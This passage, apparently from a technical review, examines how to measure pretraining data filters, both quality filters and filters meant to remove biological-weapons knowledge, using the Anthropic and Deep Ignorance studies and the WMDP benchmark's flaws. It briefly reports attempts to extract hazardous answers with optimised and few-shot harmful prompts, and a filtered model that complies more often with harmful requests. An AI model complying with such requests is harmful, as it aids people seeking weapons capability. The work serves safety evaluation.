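| DCLM's filter | 55.1% | 33.4% | 14.0 |
| Random pages in DCLM's mix | 52.8% | 32.0% | 12.5 |

The topic and format mix alone gave 84% of FineWeb-Edu's average gain but only 35% of DCLM's. Topics alone accounted for 29% of FineWeb-Edu's gain and formats alone for 33%, so its success depends on both. Most of DCLM's gain comes from which pages it picks within each topic and format. Those pages might contain fewer errors, or they might be worded more like test questions, and this experiment does not show which. Both filters also made the models worse at predicting held-out text.

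What counts as good data therefore depends on the tests. Wettig and colleagues predicted that the best mix for MMLU would favour science, history and health, while the best mix for HellaSwag would favour hobbies, fashion and tutorials. A developer can choose the mix of topics openly instead of leaving it to a classifier. *Olmo 3*, a 2025 report on a later model in the OLMo series, describes first finding the best proportions of 24 topics, which greatly increased the share of science and technology, and then favouring better pages within each topic.

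The same defence applies to format. If a test is a fair sample of what users will ask and how they will ask it, text that resembles the test also resembles the model's future work, and the gain is real. Leaked items remain a problem because users' questions will mostly be new. Few benchmarks are such a sample, since hardly anyone asks a model multiple-choice questions. Godey and colleagues' filter for good writing led to mediocre benchmark scores, yet a language model acting as judge generally preferred their models' prose to that of similar models. The models differed in more than their filters, but a developer who looked only at benchmarks would have missed this strength. The defence is weaker still for hazard benchmarks, whose designers deliberately leave out the knowledge that matters most.

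### Checks that separate the explanations

Each explanation predicts a different pattern when the developer changes the test or the corpus. In the ideal case, a gain with a single cause would behave as follows:

| Check | Leaked items | Format or style | Tested topics | General capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove copies of test items and retrain | Disappears | Remains | Remains | Remains |
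| Ask for the same facts in another format | Shrinks | Disappears | Remains | Remains |
| Test other subjects in the same format | Disappears | Remains | Disappears | Remains |
| Test other subjects in another format | Disappears | Disappears | Disappears | Remains |
| Train on random pages with the same topics | Disappears | Disappears | Remains | Disappears |

The three checks that change only the questions need no new training, so it makes sense to start with them.

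Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data*, show how such checks narrow down the cause. They selected documents to make a corpus's word frequencies more like those of seven benchmarks. Their measure was the cross-entropy

H = −Σ Q(w) log P(w), summed over the words w in the benchmarks

where Q(w) is the word's frequency in the benchmarks and P(w) its frequency in the corpus. A lower H means a closer match. They kept the best-matching fifth of FineWeb-Edu and trained models of 1.3 billion parameters on 70 billion tokens. Average accuracy on the seven benchmarks was 61.9%, against 59.1% with random documents. On four other benchmarks it was 43.4% against 42.6%, a difference smaller than the variation between random seeds. In a similar experiment on DCLM text, 3.4 points of a 4.1-point gain remained after the researchers removed documents that shared long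 phrases with the tests. That pattern points to format or topics, and word frequencies reflect both.

But searching for shared phrases misses reworded copies. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) found many such copies of programming problems in Olmo 3's training data, and no standard method removed more than 6.5% of them. They also fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 on reworded versions of half the items in MuSR, a test of reasoning about short stories. Accuracy on the other half, which the model had not been trained on in any form, rose from 66% to between 86% and 88%. Fine-tuning on texts that were only similar in topic barely helped. New questions in the style of an old benchmark can therefore overstate a model's ability.

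Spiesberger and colleagues recommend reporting a second benchmark from the same field as a control. Their control for MuSR, a set of detective puzzles, stayed at about 28%, but this is weak evidence because guessing alone gives 24%. Their control for a programming benchmark rose from 55% to 67%, so some of the gain on that benchmark carried over.

A single control can also mislead in the other direction. Godey and colleagues deliberately trained an 8-billion-parameter model on a mixture that was 16% benchmark test data. Its score on CareQA, a medical exam they left out of the mixture, rose from 39% to 56%, while its scores on three other held-out tests changed by less than 2 points. A developer who checked only CareQA would have mistaken the effect of training on test questions for a general improvement.

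## Turning the test round for hazardous knowledge

A quality filter succeeds when the model trained on its output scores higher. A hazard filter succeeds when the model scores lower on the forget domain and the same on the retain domain. Either condition is trivial to meet alone, since deleting the whole corpus would satisfy the first and deleting nothing would satisfy the second.

### Two scores and a curve

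Chen and colleagues, who work at the AI company Anthropic, report every result relative to an unfiltered model. For multiple-choice tests they use a chance-corrected score:

score = (accuracy with filtering − chance) / (accuracy without filtering − chance)

A score of 1 means that filtering changed nothing, and 0 means that the filtered model does no better than guessing. For prose and code they use perplexity, turned round so that higher is again better:

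score = 2 − (perplexity with filtering / perplexity without filtering)

If perplexity rises from 10 to 10.5, the score is 0.95. A score of 1 means the same thing under both formulas, but lower scores are not directly comparable. A score of 0.95 is a 5% rise in perplexity under one formula and the loss of 5% of the above-chance accuracy under the other, and these are not necessarily equally harmful.

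One pair of scores describes a filter at one threshold. A stricter threshold usually lowers both scores, so two filters can be hard to compare if each has only one pair. Suppose a developer tries two filters at three strengths and gets these invented chance-corrected scores:

| Share of corpus removed | Filter A: hazard | Filter A: harmless biology | Filter B: hazard | Filter B: harmless biology |
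|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.97 |
| 4% | 0.65 | 0.97 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 10% | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.80 |

Filter A is better than filter B, but the developer can see this only by comparing them at equal damage to harmless biology. When the harmless biology score is 0.97, the hazard score is 0.65 with A and 0.80 with B. When the harmless biology score is 0.90, the hazard scores are 0.40 and 0.60. If the developer instead compares the filters with 1% or 4% of the corpus removed, B looks stronger because it lowers the hazard score further, though it also does more damage.

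A curve also lets the developer wait to decide how much harmless knowledge to give up for a given reduction in hazard. With a single combined objective, they would have to decide this first. The drawback is that each point requires its own pretraining run, so the table above would take seven runs, including one for the unfiltered model. The same design works outside language. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) describes training ESM-2 models, which learn from protein sequences, at several sizes and several levels of filtering.

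### The nearest harmless subject

The choice of retain test largely determines how good a filter looks. A filter for biological weapons will hardly affect a model's knowledge of contract law, so a law exam is an easy test to pass. A test of ordinary biology is much harder. Classifiers make most of their mistakes on text that resembles their target, and a textbook chapter on viruses resembles a paper on making them more infectious. Even a perfect classifier would remove some of the model's knowledge of ordinary biology, because hazardous papers also contain a lot of ordinary cell biology.

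A broad average can hide this damage. If a filter lowered accuracy by 20 points in two of MMLU's 57 subjects and did not affect the others, the average over subjects would fall by only 0.7 points. Chen and colleagues therefore score MMLU's chemistry and biology questions separately, under the name Natural Science. In their experiments, overly strict filtering mainly lowered Natural Science accuracy, so they compared filters by plotting that accuracy against the hazard score.

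EleutherAI, the non-profit research group behind *Deep Ignorance*, also separates biology from the rest of MMLU. Its benign-biology test consists of the high-school and college biology questions, and leaves out virology and medical genetics because they overlap too much with WMDP-Bio, the biology part of the hazard benchmark WMDP. This avoids penalising a filter for removing what it was meant to remove, but it also excludes the legitimate subjects closest to the hazard, including much that a vaccine researcher or a doctor might ask about. Scoring the overlapping subjects separately seems better, since readers could then judge how much of the loss was intended.

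### Matched pairs and replacement documents

EleutherAI compares models in pairs, training both with the same recipe but one on the original corpus and the other on the filtered corpus. It can therefore attribute a gap between the two to filtering.

Filtering shortens the corpus, so the developer has to fill the gap to keep the amount of training equal. The choice of replacement documents can change the result. Suppose a corpus has 100 billion tokens, of which 4 billion are hazardous biology and 6 billion harmless biology. A filter removes all 4 billion hazardous tokens and, by mistake, 3 billion harmless ones. The developer could then

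- stop at 93 billion tokens, which gives the filtered model less training as well as less biology,
- refill the gap with fresh documents resembling the filtered corpus as a whole, which brings harmless biology back to only about 3.2 billion tokens, or
- refill it partly with fresh harmless biology, which can restore the original 6 billion.

The same filter could look damaging under the second option and nearly harmless under the third. Both results would be valid, because each reflects the combined effect of the filter and a replacement rule. A developer comparing two filters should test both with the replacement rule planned for the target model.

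Chen and colleagues drew the filtered corpus from a larger initial pool, so that both models in a pair had the same number of training examples. Their token counts can still differ if the removed documents are unusually long, as scientific papers often are. In *Deep Ignorance*, every model trained on 550 billion tokens, and the filtered models went through their data slightly more than once to reach that total. With its two-stage filter, EleutherAI replaced the removed documents with others that contained suspicious terms but that a classifier had judged harmless, to keep the share of scientific text about the same. These replacements are close to the boundary between harmless and hazardous text, so they preserve biology knowledge well, but any hazardous document the classifier wrongly clears can return as a replacement.

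### The floor effect

A filter cannot visibly lower a hazard score that is already at chance, so the proxy model must be large enough, or at least trained enough, to score above chance without filtering. Small models often learn too little virology to do better than guessing on WMDP questions, whether or not their data was filtered, and a developer might mistake the filtered model's low score for evidence that the filter worked.

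A baseline only slightly above chance is nearly as bad, because the chance-corrected score divides by that small margin. If both accuracies have independent standard errors of size σ, the standard error of the score is roughly

σ / (accuracy without filtering − chance) × √(1 + score²)

With errors of 0.4 percentage points and a true score of 0.67, this gives:

| Accuracy without filtering | Margin over chance | Standard error of the score |
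|---|---|---|
| 27% | 2 points | 0.24 |
| 33.7% | 8.7 points | 0.055 |
| 50% | 25 points | 0.019 |

In the top row, a filter that removed a third of the measured knowledge would be hard to tell from one that removed nothing.

The test also cannot show which of two filters removed more once both have brought accuracy down to chance, 25%. The same weakness is more dangerous in retain tests. If the unfiltered model scores at chance on college biology, a filter could remove most of the biology in the corpus and still appear to have done no harm. A developer should therefore check that the unfiltered model scores well above chance on both kinds of test before interpreting the filtered model's scores.

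One remedy is to measure loss, as Rathi and Radford did. Another is to raise the baseline, as EleutherAI did by adding more science data to the last phase of training.

### Anthropic's comparison

Chen and colleagues set out to remove information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. They tried six ways of recognising it:

- a small language model fine-tuned on labelled harmful and harmless text
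- Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a far larger model, working from a written definition of harmful content
- a second version of that classifier, whose definition concentrated on a different aspect of CBRN weapons
- holdout loss, which flags a document if a model specialised in CBRN text predicts it much better than an ordinary model does
- a fastText classifier
- a list of hazardous names, with each document scored by how densely the names occur in it

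No labelled documents were available, so the researchers had language models write some. Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced the harmless documents by answering chemistry and biology questions from MMLU. A version of it trained only to be helpful, and so without the usual refusals, produced the harmful ones by answering questions from WMDP. On this collection, the better of the two definition-based Sonnet classifiers had the highest F1, 0.96, and the small fine-tuned model came next with 0.94. (The researchers gave the list of names no F1, because they had designed it to catch only certain specific harms.)

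Running Sonnet on a whole pretraining corpus would have cost too much, so the researchers used the small model for the full scan. They tested it alone, together with the list of names, and with Sonnet as a second step. They pretrained pairs of models from scratch, with several thresholds for each filter.

The small model alone was the best choice. At the threshold the researchers highlight, accuracy on the WMDP questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, each with a reported error of ±0.4. The chance-corrected score is

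(30.8 − 25) / (33.7 − 25) = 5.8 / 8.7 = 0.67

which is the 33% reduction that they report. If the two errors are independent standard errors, the uncertainty in that figure is about 5.5 percentage points, so the true reduction probably lies somewhere between 22% and 44%. The fall itself is about five times its standard error and is very unlikely to be chance. It is also small in absolute terms. If a model either knows an answer or guesses among the four options, the unfiltered model knew about 11.6% of the answers and the filtered one about 7.7%.

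At that threshold, none of the retain tests (prose, code, mathematics, MMLU as a whole and Natural Science) showed a significant drop. Across all thresholds, only mathematics gave mixed results, with filtering harming performance at some settings and helping at others. Because the researchers picked their threshold from a curve of noisy results, a repeat of the experiment may show a slightly worse trade-off. They describe the models only as medium-sized, which makes it hard to judge how the same filter would affect a larger model.

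### A second stage that made things worse

Adding the list of names did not consistently help, perhaps because the small model already caught most documents containing them. Although Sonnet was the classifier with the best F1, the hazard score with it added was slightly higher than with no filter.

Chen and colleagues suggest that real web documents differ too much from the synthetic ones they had used to measure F1. They also suspect that harm is too subtle to define in a prompt, but that a fine-tuned model can learn it from examples.

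The first explanation accounts convincingly for the misleading F1. Every synthetic document was a tidy answer to an exam question, and the harmless half covered general chemistry and biology. A classifier could do well by telling weapons questions from school science, without having to tell a hazardous virology paper from an ordinary one. The researchers also read samples of flagged documents, but this could not have exposed the problem, because it checks precision and does not show which documents a filter misses.

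Neither explanation accounts for a rise in the score, but the true score probably rose little, if at all. If Sonnet let through most of the documents that taught the answers, the filtered corpus was almost as informative as the original, and the true score was close to 1. With errors of 0.4 points on each accuracy, the measured score would have a standard error of about 0.065, so a result slightly above 1 would be unsurprising. The filter may instead have removed documents that discussed weapons without teaching much, like the locksmiths' advertisements in the earlier example, and more informative text may have taken their place. Nobody has tested either possibility by examining what the two-stage filter removed.

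### How Deep Ignorance built its filters

EleutherAI worked with the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford on a larger and much more open comparison, *Deep Ignorance*, published in August 2025 and revised in February 2026. Its filter has up to two stages and aims to remove the knowledge that WMDP-Bio tests.

The first stage is a blocklist of 6,178 terms. Meta's open model Llama 3.3 70B extracted technical terms from 15,231 papers that WMDP's creators had labelled as close to biological threats, then kept only those relevant to biological risk in a second pass. EleutherAI also dropped terms that were too common in general biology papers. About 92% of pretraining documents contain fewer than two of the remaining terms and stay in the corpus without further checks.

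The second stage is ModernBERT-Large, a small text classifier, which reads only the documents the blocklist has caught. EleutherAI fine-tuned it on about 198,000 labelled documents. Since the labelled originals were nearly all scientific papers, the team had another model rewrite many of them as lectures, articles and exams, and added web pages labelled by Llama. The classifier removes a document if it gives any part of the text more than about a 1% probability of being hazardous, a deliberately low threshold. Even when both stages run over the whole corpus, building and applying the filter adds 0.83% to the computation for training one model.

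Training had two phases. The models first read 500 billion tokens of deduplicated DCLM web text. They then read 50 billion tokens of a richer mixture, half of it new web text and the rest mainly academic papers, Wikipedia and instruction-following examples. This final phase is called annealing. The two main filters differ only there:

| | Pretraining phase | Annealing phase | Documents removed |
|---|---|---|---|
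| Strong filter | Blocklist alone | Blocklist alone | 8.42% and 9.36% |
| Weak filter | Blocklist alone | Blocklist, then ModernBERT | 8.42% and 4.96% |

The names "weak" and "strong" can be misleading, because the two filters are equally strict for the first 500 billion of the 550 billion tokens.

The models have 6.9 billion parameters each, and one full run took about five days on 128 H100 chips. To avoid the floor effect, EleutherAI put more science in the annealing mixture than there was in the recipe it was based on, and trained long enough for the unfiltered model to pass 50% on WMDP-Bio. It used the rest of its compute for more filtering experiments instead of longer training, so the models are weaker than others of their size. OLMo 2's 7-billion-parameter model, for example, scores 67% on WMDP-Bio.

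### What happened to the scores

Before any attempt to restore the missing knowledge, the results were:

| | Unfiltered | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP-Bio | 52.8% | 39.9% | 41.2% |
| MMLU | 44.9% | 43.2% | 44.8% |
| PIQA (everyday physical reasoning) | 76.4% | 75.7% | 76.9% |
| LAMBADA | 47.1% | 47.3% | 54.1% |
| HellaSwag | 55.8% | 55.9% | 55.8% |

The chance-corrected hazard scores are 0.54 for the strong filter and 0.58 for the weak one, so each filter removed a little under half of the measured knowledge, though both filtered models are close to chance on one of EleutherAI's corrected question sets. The difference between the two filters is too small to matter, since WMDP-Bio has about 1,270 questions, which gives each accuracy a standard error of about 1.4 points.

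These reductions look better than Anthropic's 33%, but the two studies used different models, hazards and degrees of strictness. Both show that filtering can lower a hazard score far more than it lowers general scores.

The retain results favour the weak filter. The model trained with it scores almost the same on MMLU as the unfiltered model. The strong filter's model scores 1.7 points lower than the unfiltered one, which gives it a chance-corrected score of 0.91, a loss of about a tenth of the unfiltered model's margin above guessing. Some of that loss may be intended, since MMLU includes virology. EleutherAI also trained models with the two-stage filter in the pretraining phase, and the pattern held. Both models whose annealing text passed through the blocklist alone scored 43.2% on MMLU, while the two whose annealing text the classifier also checked scored 43.9% and 44.8%. Filter precision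 seems to matter most in the last phase of training, where useful scientific text is concentrated, although there was only one model for each combination.

The weak filter's apparent 7-point gain on LAMBADA deserves little weight. Removing text about pathogens is unlikely to improve a model's ability to finish a story passage. In another experiment in the paper, the fully trained unfiltered model scores 51.9% on LAMBADA instead of 47.1%, and using that score as the baseline would cut the gain to about 2 points.

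The evidence is thinnest for high-school and college biology, the hardest retain test. EleutherAI plots these scores as bars without printing the numbers. It describes the effects on general tests as minor, but its claim of no apparent net degradation covers only abilities outside biology. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that the filters preserved unrelated knowledge, but less exact evidence for neighbouring knowledge.

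EleutherAI also compared filtering with circuit breaking, a method applied after pretraining that scrambles a model's internal activity when it processes hazardous text. Circuit breaking lowered multiple-choice hazard scores somewhat more than filtering did, but filtering did better under cloze scoring. When the prompt contained 16 solved questions as examples, filtering still beat no safeguard, but circuit breaking beat filtering. Against prompts that an algorithm had optimised to draw out correct answers, filtering did better on average.

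### A crude filter that worked

The blocklist is a poor classifier by the usual measures. On a test set made from WMDP's documents, its precision was 58% and its recall 98%, for an F1 of 0.73. Adding web pages to the test set lowered its precision to 44% and its F1 to 0.61. Sonnet's F1 in the Anthropic study was 0.96, though on different documents. Yet filtering with the blocklist greatly reduced the trained model's hazardous knowledge, while the filter that included Sonnet did not.

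This makes sense if missed documents do more harm than wrongly removed ones, a difference that F1 does not reflect. A model can learn a fact from the few hazardous documents that remain, whereas it can usually learn harmless facts from many other pages. The blocklist's 98% recall may be an overestimate, because the terms came from the same collection of papers as much of the test set, and EleutherAI did not measure precision or recall on the training corpus itself. But the results from the trained models confirm that the blocklist caught enough of the hazardous documents.

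The filters' mistakes are easy to find. Randomly chosen documents that the weak filter removed include a news report on oil prices during the Covid pandemic, a Wikipedia article about a basketball tournament that the pandemic cut short, and a programmer's question about protecting software from reverse engineering. Most of the removed posts from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, were probably harmless.

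Removing so much innocent text had so little effect that EleutherAI now thinks filtering too little is a more common problem than filtering too much. That conclusion is reasonable for the abilities it tested. The paper warns that losing so much data could change a model in ways that standard benchmarks miss, and a specialist would notice gaps that school exams don't cover. EleutherAI also released a model trained with a much looser ModernBERT threshold, which removed only 0.94% of pretraining documents and 2.02% of annealing documents, but did not include it in its table of results. That model's scores would show whether most of the benefit comes from removing a small core of clearly hazardous text.

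### Facts and behaviour

The method appears to work for knowledge and much less well for behaviour. EleutherAI tested two 1.7-billion-parameter models from an earlier study, one of which had been trained on text filtered to remove toxic and harmful content. Both had then learned to follow instructions safely, but the filtered model was considerably more likely than the other to comply with harmful requests when the prompt contained examples of harmful answers.

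EleutherAI suggests this is because precise facts come from a small subset of documents, which a filter can remove. Rudeness or willingness to help with a crime doesn't require precise information, and a model may need some exposure to bad behaviour to learn to refuse it. Two small models are limited evidence for such a general distinction, but *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) reaches a similar view from a wider set of studies, finding that filtering seems more effective for broad domains of knowledge than for narrower behaviours. A developer who wants to filter for behaviour would need a different forget test, because a model that can accurately describe an insult may never use one.

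### What developers disclose

Several companies mention hazard filtering in the documents that accompany their models. Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025) quotes the model card for OpenAI's open-weight model of that year, in which the company says it reused "the CBRN pre-training filters from GPT-4o". EleutherAI reviewed such statements from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta and found that none gave precise details of what the filter removed, how much it removed or how the company had judged its success. Chen and colleagues' study does compare trained models, but they are research models, not products.

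Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes an open-weight model with 501 billion parameters and lists pretraining filtering among its safety measures. The filtering removed near-duplicates, personal data and sexual content. Reflection plans to add detection tailored to individual harms for future models. The finished model answered 52% of the text questions on a virology test correctly, against 21.1% for human experts. The report doesn't compare filtered and unfiltered training, so this score can't show how any filter affected the model's knowledge.

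Developers of biological models say more about what data they leave out. According to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Evo 2's training data exclude the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes (the group that includes animals and plants), and ESM3-open's exclude a large set of viral proteins. The study trains its own models because it was still unclear whether findings from language models would apply to biological ones.

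The lack of public comparisons makes disagreements hard to settle. In *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform*, O'Brien, lead author of *Deep Ignorance*, welcomes the agreement between that paper and Anthropic's results, but finds both difficult to reconcile with negative results from OpenAI. The difference could lie in the filters, the model sizes or the tests, and a matched pair with published settings would narrow it down. Anthropic has since called filtering "a blunt instrument" because it produces one model with one fixed set of capabilities. A biologist with a good reason to ask loses the same knowledge as everyone else, and a retain test has to capture that loss.

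Almost no one could afford to train a full-scale model twice, but a pair of proxy models would be affordable. Training two models of the size and training length used in *Deep Ignorance* takes about 4.5 × 10²² operations, by the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token. Beam, which uses 23.4 billion of its parameters for each token and trained on 23.8 trillion tokens, took about 3.3 × 10²⁴, so a matched pair would have added about 1.4%. EleutherAI offers another reason for the silence. Companies, it argues, gain nothing from revealing their pretraining methods to competitors and may expose themselves to copyright lawsuits.

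## What a hazard benchmark score contains

Chen et al. and EleutherAI both judged their hazard filters mainly by accuracy on WMDP questions. A model can answer such a question correctly by recalling the fact, guessing, ruling out some of the options, or using clues in the wording. A filter may affect each of these differently.

### The questions in WMDP

Academics and technical consultants from 21 organisations, including the Center for AI Safety and the biosecurity group SecureBio, wrote WMDP. Li and colleagues put the cost at more than $200,000, or about $50 a question. The first release had 4,157 questions, but the version published at a conference later in 2024 has 3,668. Of these, 1,987 are about computer security, 1,273 about biology and 408 about chemistry, according to *ICCU* (2026), a paper on making models forget selected knowledge. Computer security therefore makes up more than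 half of the overall score, so a developer testing a biology filter should use only the biology part, WMDP-Bio.

For each subject, the writers set out the stages of an attack and wrote questions about what an attacker would need to know at each stage. At least two experts from different organisations checked every question, and two more looked for sensitive information in the biology and chemistry questions. The benchmark uses harmless precursor questions on the assumption that a model that has never learned the earlier steps will probably not know the later ones.

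Li and colleagues partly checked this assumption using 122 biology questions they had withheld as too sensitive to publish. They tested two models on these and on the public questions, before and after a procedure meant to remove hazardous knowledge. Each model's accuracy was similar on the two sets both times, which supports using harmless questions as a stand-in. But the private questions came from the same writing process and had the same format, so they may share any flaws of the public ones.

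### Knowledge, guessing and cues

Suppose a model knows the answers to a fraction k of four-option questions and guesses the rest at random. Its expected accuracy is

accuracy = k + (1 − k) / 4

By this formula, the unfiltered model in *Deep Ignorance*, which scored 52.8% on WMDP-Bio, knew 37% of the answers. But guesses are often better than random. A model that can rule out one wrong option has a one-in-three chance, and a model that can rule out two has an even chance. A cue in the wording can help just as much. If g is the share of unknown questions that the model still gets right, then

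accuracy = k + (1 − k) × g

WMDP-Bio contains at least one strong cue to the correct answer. EleutherAI found that always choosing the longest option gives 46% accuracy, perhaps because correct answers tend to need more qualification than wrong ones. This rule requires no knowledge of biology, yet it scores higher than both of EleutherAI's main filtered models (40% and 41%), so those models don't follow it consistently. If the unfiltered model followed the rule whenever it didn't know an answer, and the rule was also right 46% of the time on those questions, k would be only 13%.

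Not knowing g can mislead a developer in either direction, as two invented cases show:

| | Answers known (k) | Success at guessing (g) | Accuracy | Chance-corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter removes every fact but no cues | 30% → 0% | 35% → 35% | 54.5% → 35% | 0.34 |
| Filter removes no facts but weakens cues | 15% → 15% | 45% → 30% | 53.3% → 40.5% | 0.55 |

In the upper row, all of the knowledge is gone, but a third of it seems to remain. In the lower row, the model has only become worse at guessing, perhaps because it was trained on less biology, but the result is almost the same as that of EleutherAI's strong filter, whose chance-corrected score was 0.54.

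### The robust multiple-choice set

EleutherAI looked for questions with such cues by giving three open models only the answer options. Llama 3.3 70B chose correctly 55% of the time, Llama 4 Scout 51% and OLMo 2 32B 50%. Llama 3.3's training data end in December 2023, three months before WMDP came out, so the model is unlikely to have memorised the answers.

EleutherAI dropped the 405 questions that all three models got right and called the other 868 the robust set. The three models' average accuracy from the options alone on that set works out to about 30%, not far above chance. A different model might do better, since EleutherAI used these three to choose the questions.

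The filters had a large effect on the dropped questions too:

| | All 1,273 questions | 405 dropped questions | 868 robust questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 52.8% | 73.3% | 43.2% |
| Strong filter | 39.9% | 49.1% | 34.7% |
| Weak filter | 41.2% | 56.8% | 33.9% |

Removing biology text lowered accuracy on the 405 questions by 24 points with the strong filter and 17 with the weak one. It should have made little difference if the models had answered purely from cues such as length, so knowledge of biology apparently helps a model choose well even when it sees only the answer options.

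A model that sees only the options of a multiple-choice question may pick the odd one out, which is a shallow trick, or it may infer the question and answer it. *BenchMarker* (2026), a toolkit for finding flaws in such tests, therefore flags a question only if models can answer it from the options alone but reconstruct the question incorrectly. EleutherAI did not check reconstructions, so it probably dropped some fair questions along with the flawed ones.

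### The cloze set and the ranking of safeguards

EleutherAI's other corrected set uses cloze scoring, so the model has no list of options to compare. OpenAI's o3 model picked out 197 questions that don't work without the list, for example because one option is "all of the above". The remaining 1,076 form the verified cloze set. Models score much lower on this set. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, for example, gets 46% on it, compared with 65% on the robust set and 72% on all of WMDP-Bio.

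The gap between two models can also depend on which set is used. Google's Gemma 3 4B scores 9 points higher than EleutherAI's unfiltered model on the robust set, but both score 36% on the cloze set. Much of Gemma's lead may therefore come from being better at choosing between options.

The same problem affects the comparison between filtering and circuit breaking. A developer can combine circuit breaking with latent adversarial training, which disturbs the model's internal activity to bring out unwanted answers and trains the model not to give them. EleutherAI's *deep-ignorance-unfiltered*, the web page for the baseline model, lists these scores:

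| | Robust set | Cloze set | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 43.0% | 36.3% | 39.7% |
| Extra-weak filter | 38.0% | 29.4% | 33.7% |
| Weak filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 30.4% |
| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 29.9% |
| Circuit breaking | 29.5% | 29.1% | 29.3% |
| Circuit breaking with latent adversarial training | 27.4% | 24.4% | 25.9% |

(EleutherAI's figures for the same model on the robust set differ by up to 0.7 points from one table to another, well within the standard error of about 1.7.)

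Circuit breaking beats the strong filter by 6 points on the robust set but loses to it by 5 on the cloze set. A developer who used only one set would confidently choose the method that does worse on the other, and averaging the two sets makes the methods look equal. Adding latent adversarial training to circuit breaking removes this reversal. The combination beats the strong filter by 8 points on the robust set and ties with it on the cloze set. Both score at chance on the cloze set, so the floor effect prevents any further comparison there.

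The reversal may occur because a filtered model can still use its general knowledge of biology to compare the options. Circuit breaking disrupts the processing of hazardous text, including the options themselves, so it may prevent the model from eliminating wrong options as well as from recalling the answer. If so, part of circuit breaking's apparent benefit on the robust set comes from making the model worse at taking the test.

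The extra-weak filter, which removed only about 1% to 2% of documents, achieved 65% of the strong filter's reduction on the robust set and 59% on the cloze set. A small group of clearly hazardous documents thus seems to account for more than half of the reduction, although these percentages are rough because they are based on only one model per filter.

### Two kinds of test-taking skill

A biology filter might also remove exam questions, leaving a model less practised at multiple-choice tests. EleutherAI checked this by further training the unfiltered model and the weakly filtered one on 98,764 multiple-choice documents from MMLU's training questions, excluding any that its blocklist caught. On the robust set, the unfiltered model's score rose from 43.6% to 45.6% and the filtered model's from 33.9% to 35.8%. The gap stayed at just under 10 points, so lack of practice with the format does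 not explain it.

Both models had already seen many multiple-choice questions, because their annealing mixture included 8.4 billion tokens of Flan, a collection of instructions and answers that contains many of them. The result might be different for a corpus with little such text, so the check is worth repeating there. The extra training also lowered MMLU accuracy by 2 to 3 points and raised LAMBADA accuracy by 8 to 10, even though LAMBADA is not multiple-choice.

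EleutherAI's experiment with false documents suggests that a hazard benchmark score includes a skill tied to the subject. The team had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite papers on hazardous biology to make them false. One version contained errors that a non-expert would not notice, and the other was near-nonsense full of school-level cell biology. EleutherAI added these documents to the annealing phase of strongly filtered models, expecting the hazard score to fall further, but it often rose.

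EleutherAI suspects that the false text made the models familiar enough with biological concepts to exploit cues in the questions, which would mean that g rose while k stayed the same. This is plausible, but k may have risen a little too in the version with subtle errors, because Claude had instructions to leave common-knowledge biology unchanged and may have left in other true statements by mistake. Models can also learn associations from text that doesn't state facts correctly, as Mohri and colleagues found with shuffled web pages.

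General practice with multiple-choice questions seems to have been about equal in the filtered and unfiltered models, so it cancels out when a developer compares them. But a hazard filter removes the text that teaches a subject's vocabulary, so some of the fall in a multiple-choice hazard score may be a loss of familiarity with that vocabulary rather than a loss of facts. That loss of familiarity is unlikely to explain the whole fall, because the strong filter also reduced accuracy on the cloze set from 36% to chance. Neither experiment addresses the overlap between the papers behind EleutherAI's filter and those behind WMDP.

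### Newer tests and small models

Developers still use WMDP. Amazon (2026) reports that its Nova 2.0 Lite model scored 71% on the chemistry part. Amazon also uses ProtocolQA, a set of 108 questions that each require the model to fix one error in a laboratory procedure. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) object in *DRYLAB-Bench* that fixed answer options provide cues, and that WMDP tests whether a model has hazardous knowledge but not whether it can apply it. Their benchmark has models use specialised software to propose biological designs, and scores the designs against existing laboratory measurements.

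Other newer tests cover practical laboratory problems. The best known is the Virology Capabilities Test of 2025. According to SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, it originally had 322 questions, many with an image. *AIs are expert level at many virology skills* reports that expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities, while OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8%.

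Reflection tested its Beam model on the text-only questions from a later version, and on two similar tests on human pathogens and molecular biology. Each question lists four to ten statements, and a model gets credit only if it selects all the correct ones and no others. A random selection has at most a 1 in 16 chance of being right, so guessing adds little to the score.

This rule makes the tests less useful for weak models. If a model judges each of six statements correctly with probability p, independently of the others, its expected score is p⁶, which is 12% when p is 0.7 and 5% when p is 0.6. A filter that lowered p from 0.7 to 0.6 would halve the model's margin over guessing on each statement, but the score would fall by only 7 points. The human-pathogen test has 100 questions, so that difference would be hard to tell from noise.

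Free-response tests have no answer options, so the score depends on the grader as well as on the model. World-Class Biology has 96 questions about research scenarios. In Reflection's evaluation, three language models graded each answer against an expert's rubric, and the majority decided. Beam scored 37.9%, while biologists with doctorates averaged less than 14%. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) lists an earlier version of World-Class Biology and an open-ended form of ProtocolQA. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes long-form questions on biological threats. Another OpenAI model grades the answers, and a biosecurity expert has given feedback on the grading.

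Agent tasks also give the model tools. In one task from *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026), models write a program for a laboratory robot. Human experts averaged 20% on this task, and two of the models scored 100%. Three models refused every attempt at another task, so their results there are little evidence of whether they could have done it.

A small proxy model that has only been pretrained cannot complete most of these tests in their current form. EleutherAI says its models tend to repeat themselves and cannot follow instructions, and it recommends structured benchmarks for them. Free-response and agent tasks would require further training. A developer could train the filtered and unfiltered models on the same harmless instructions, but their scores would then also depend on that training.

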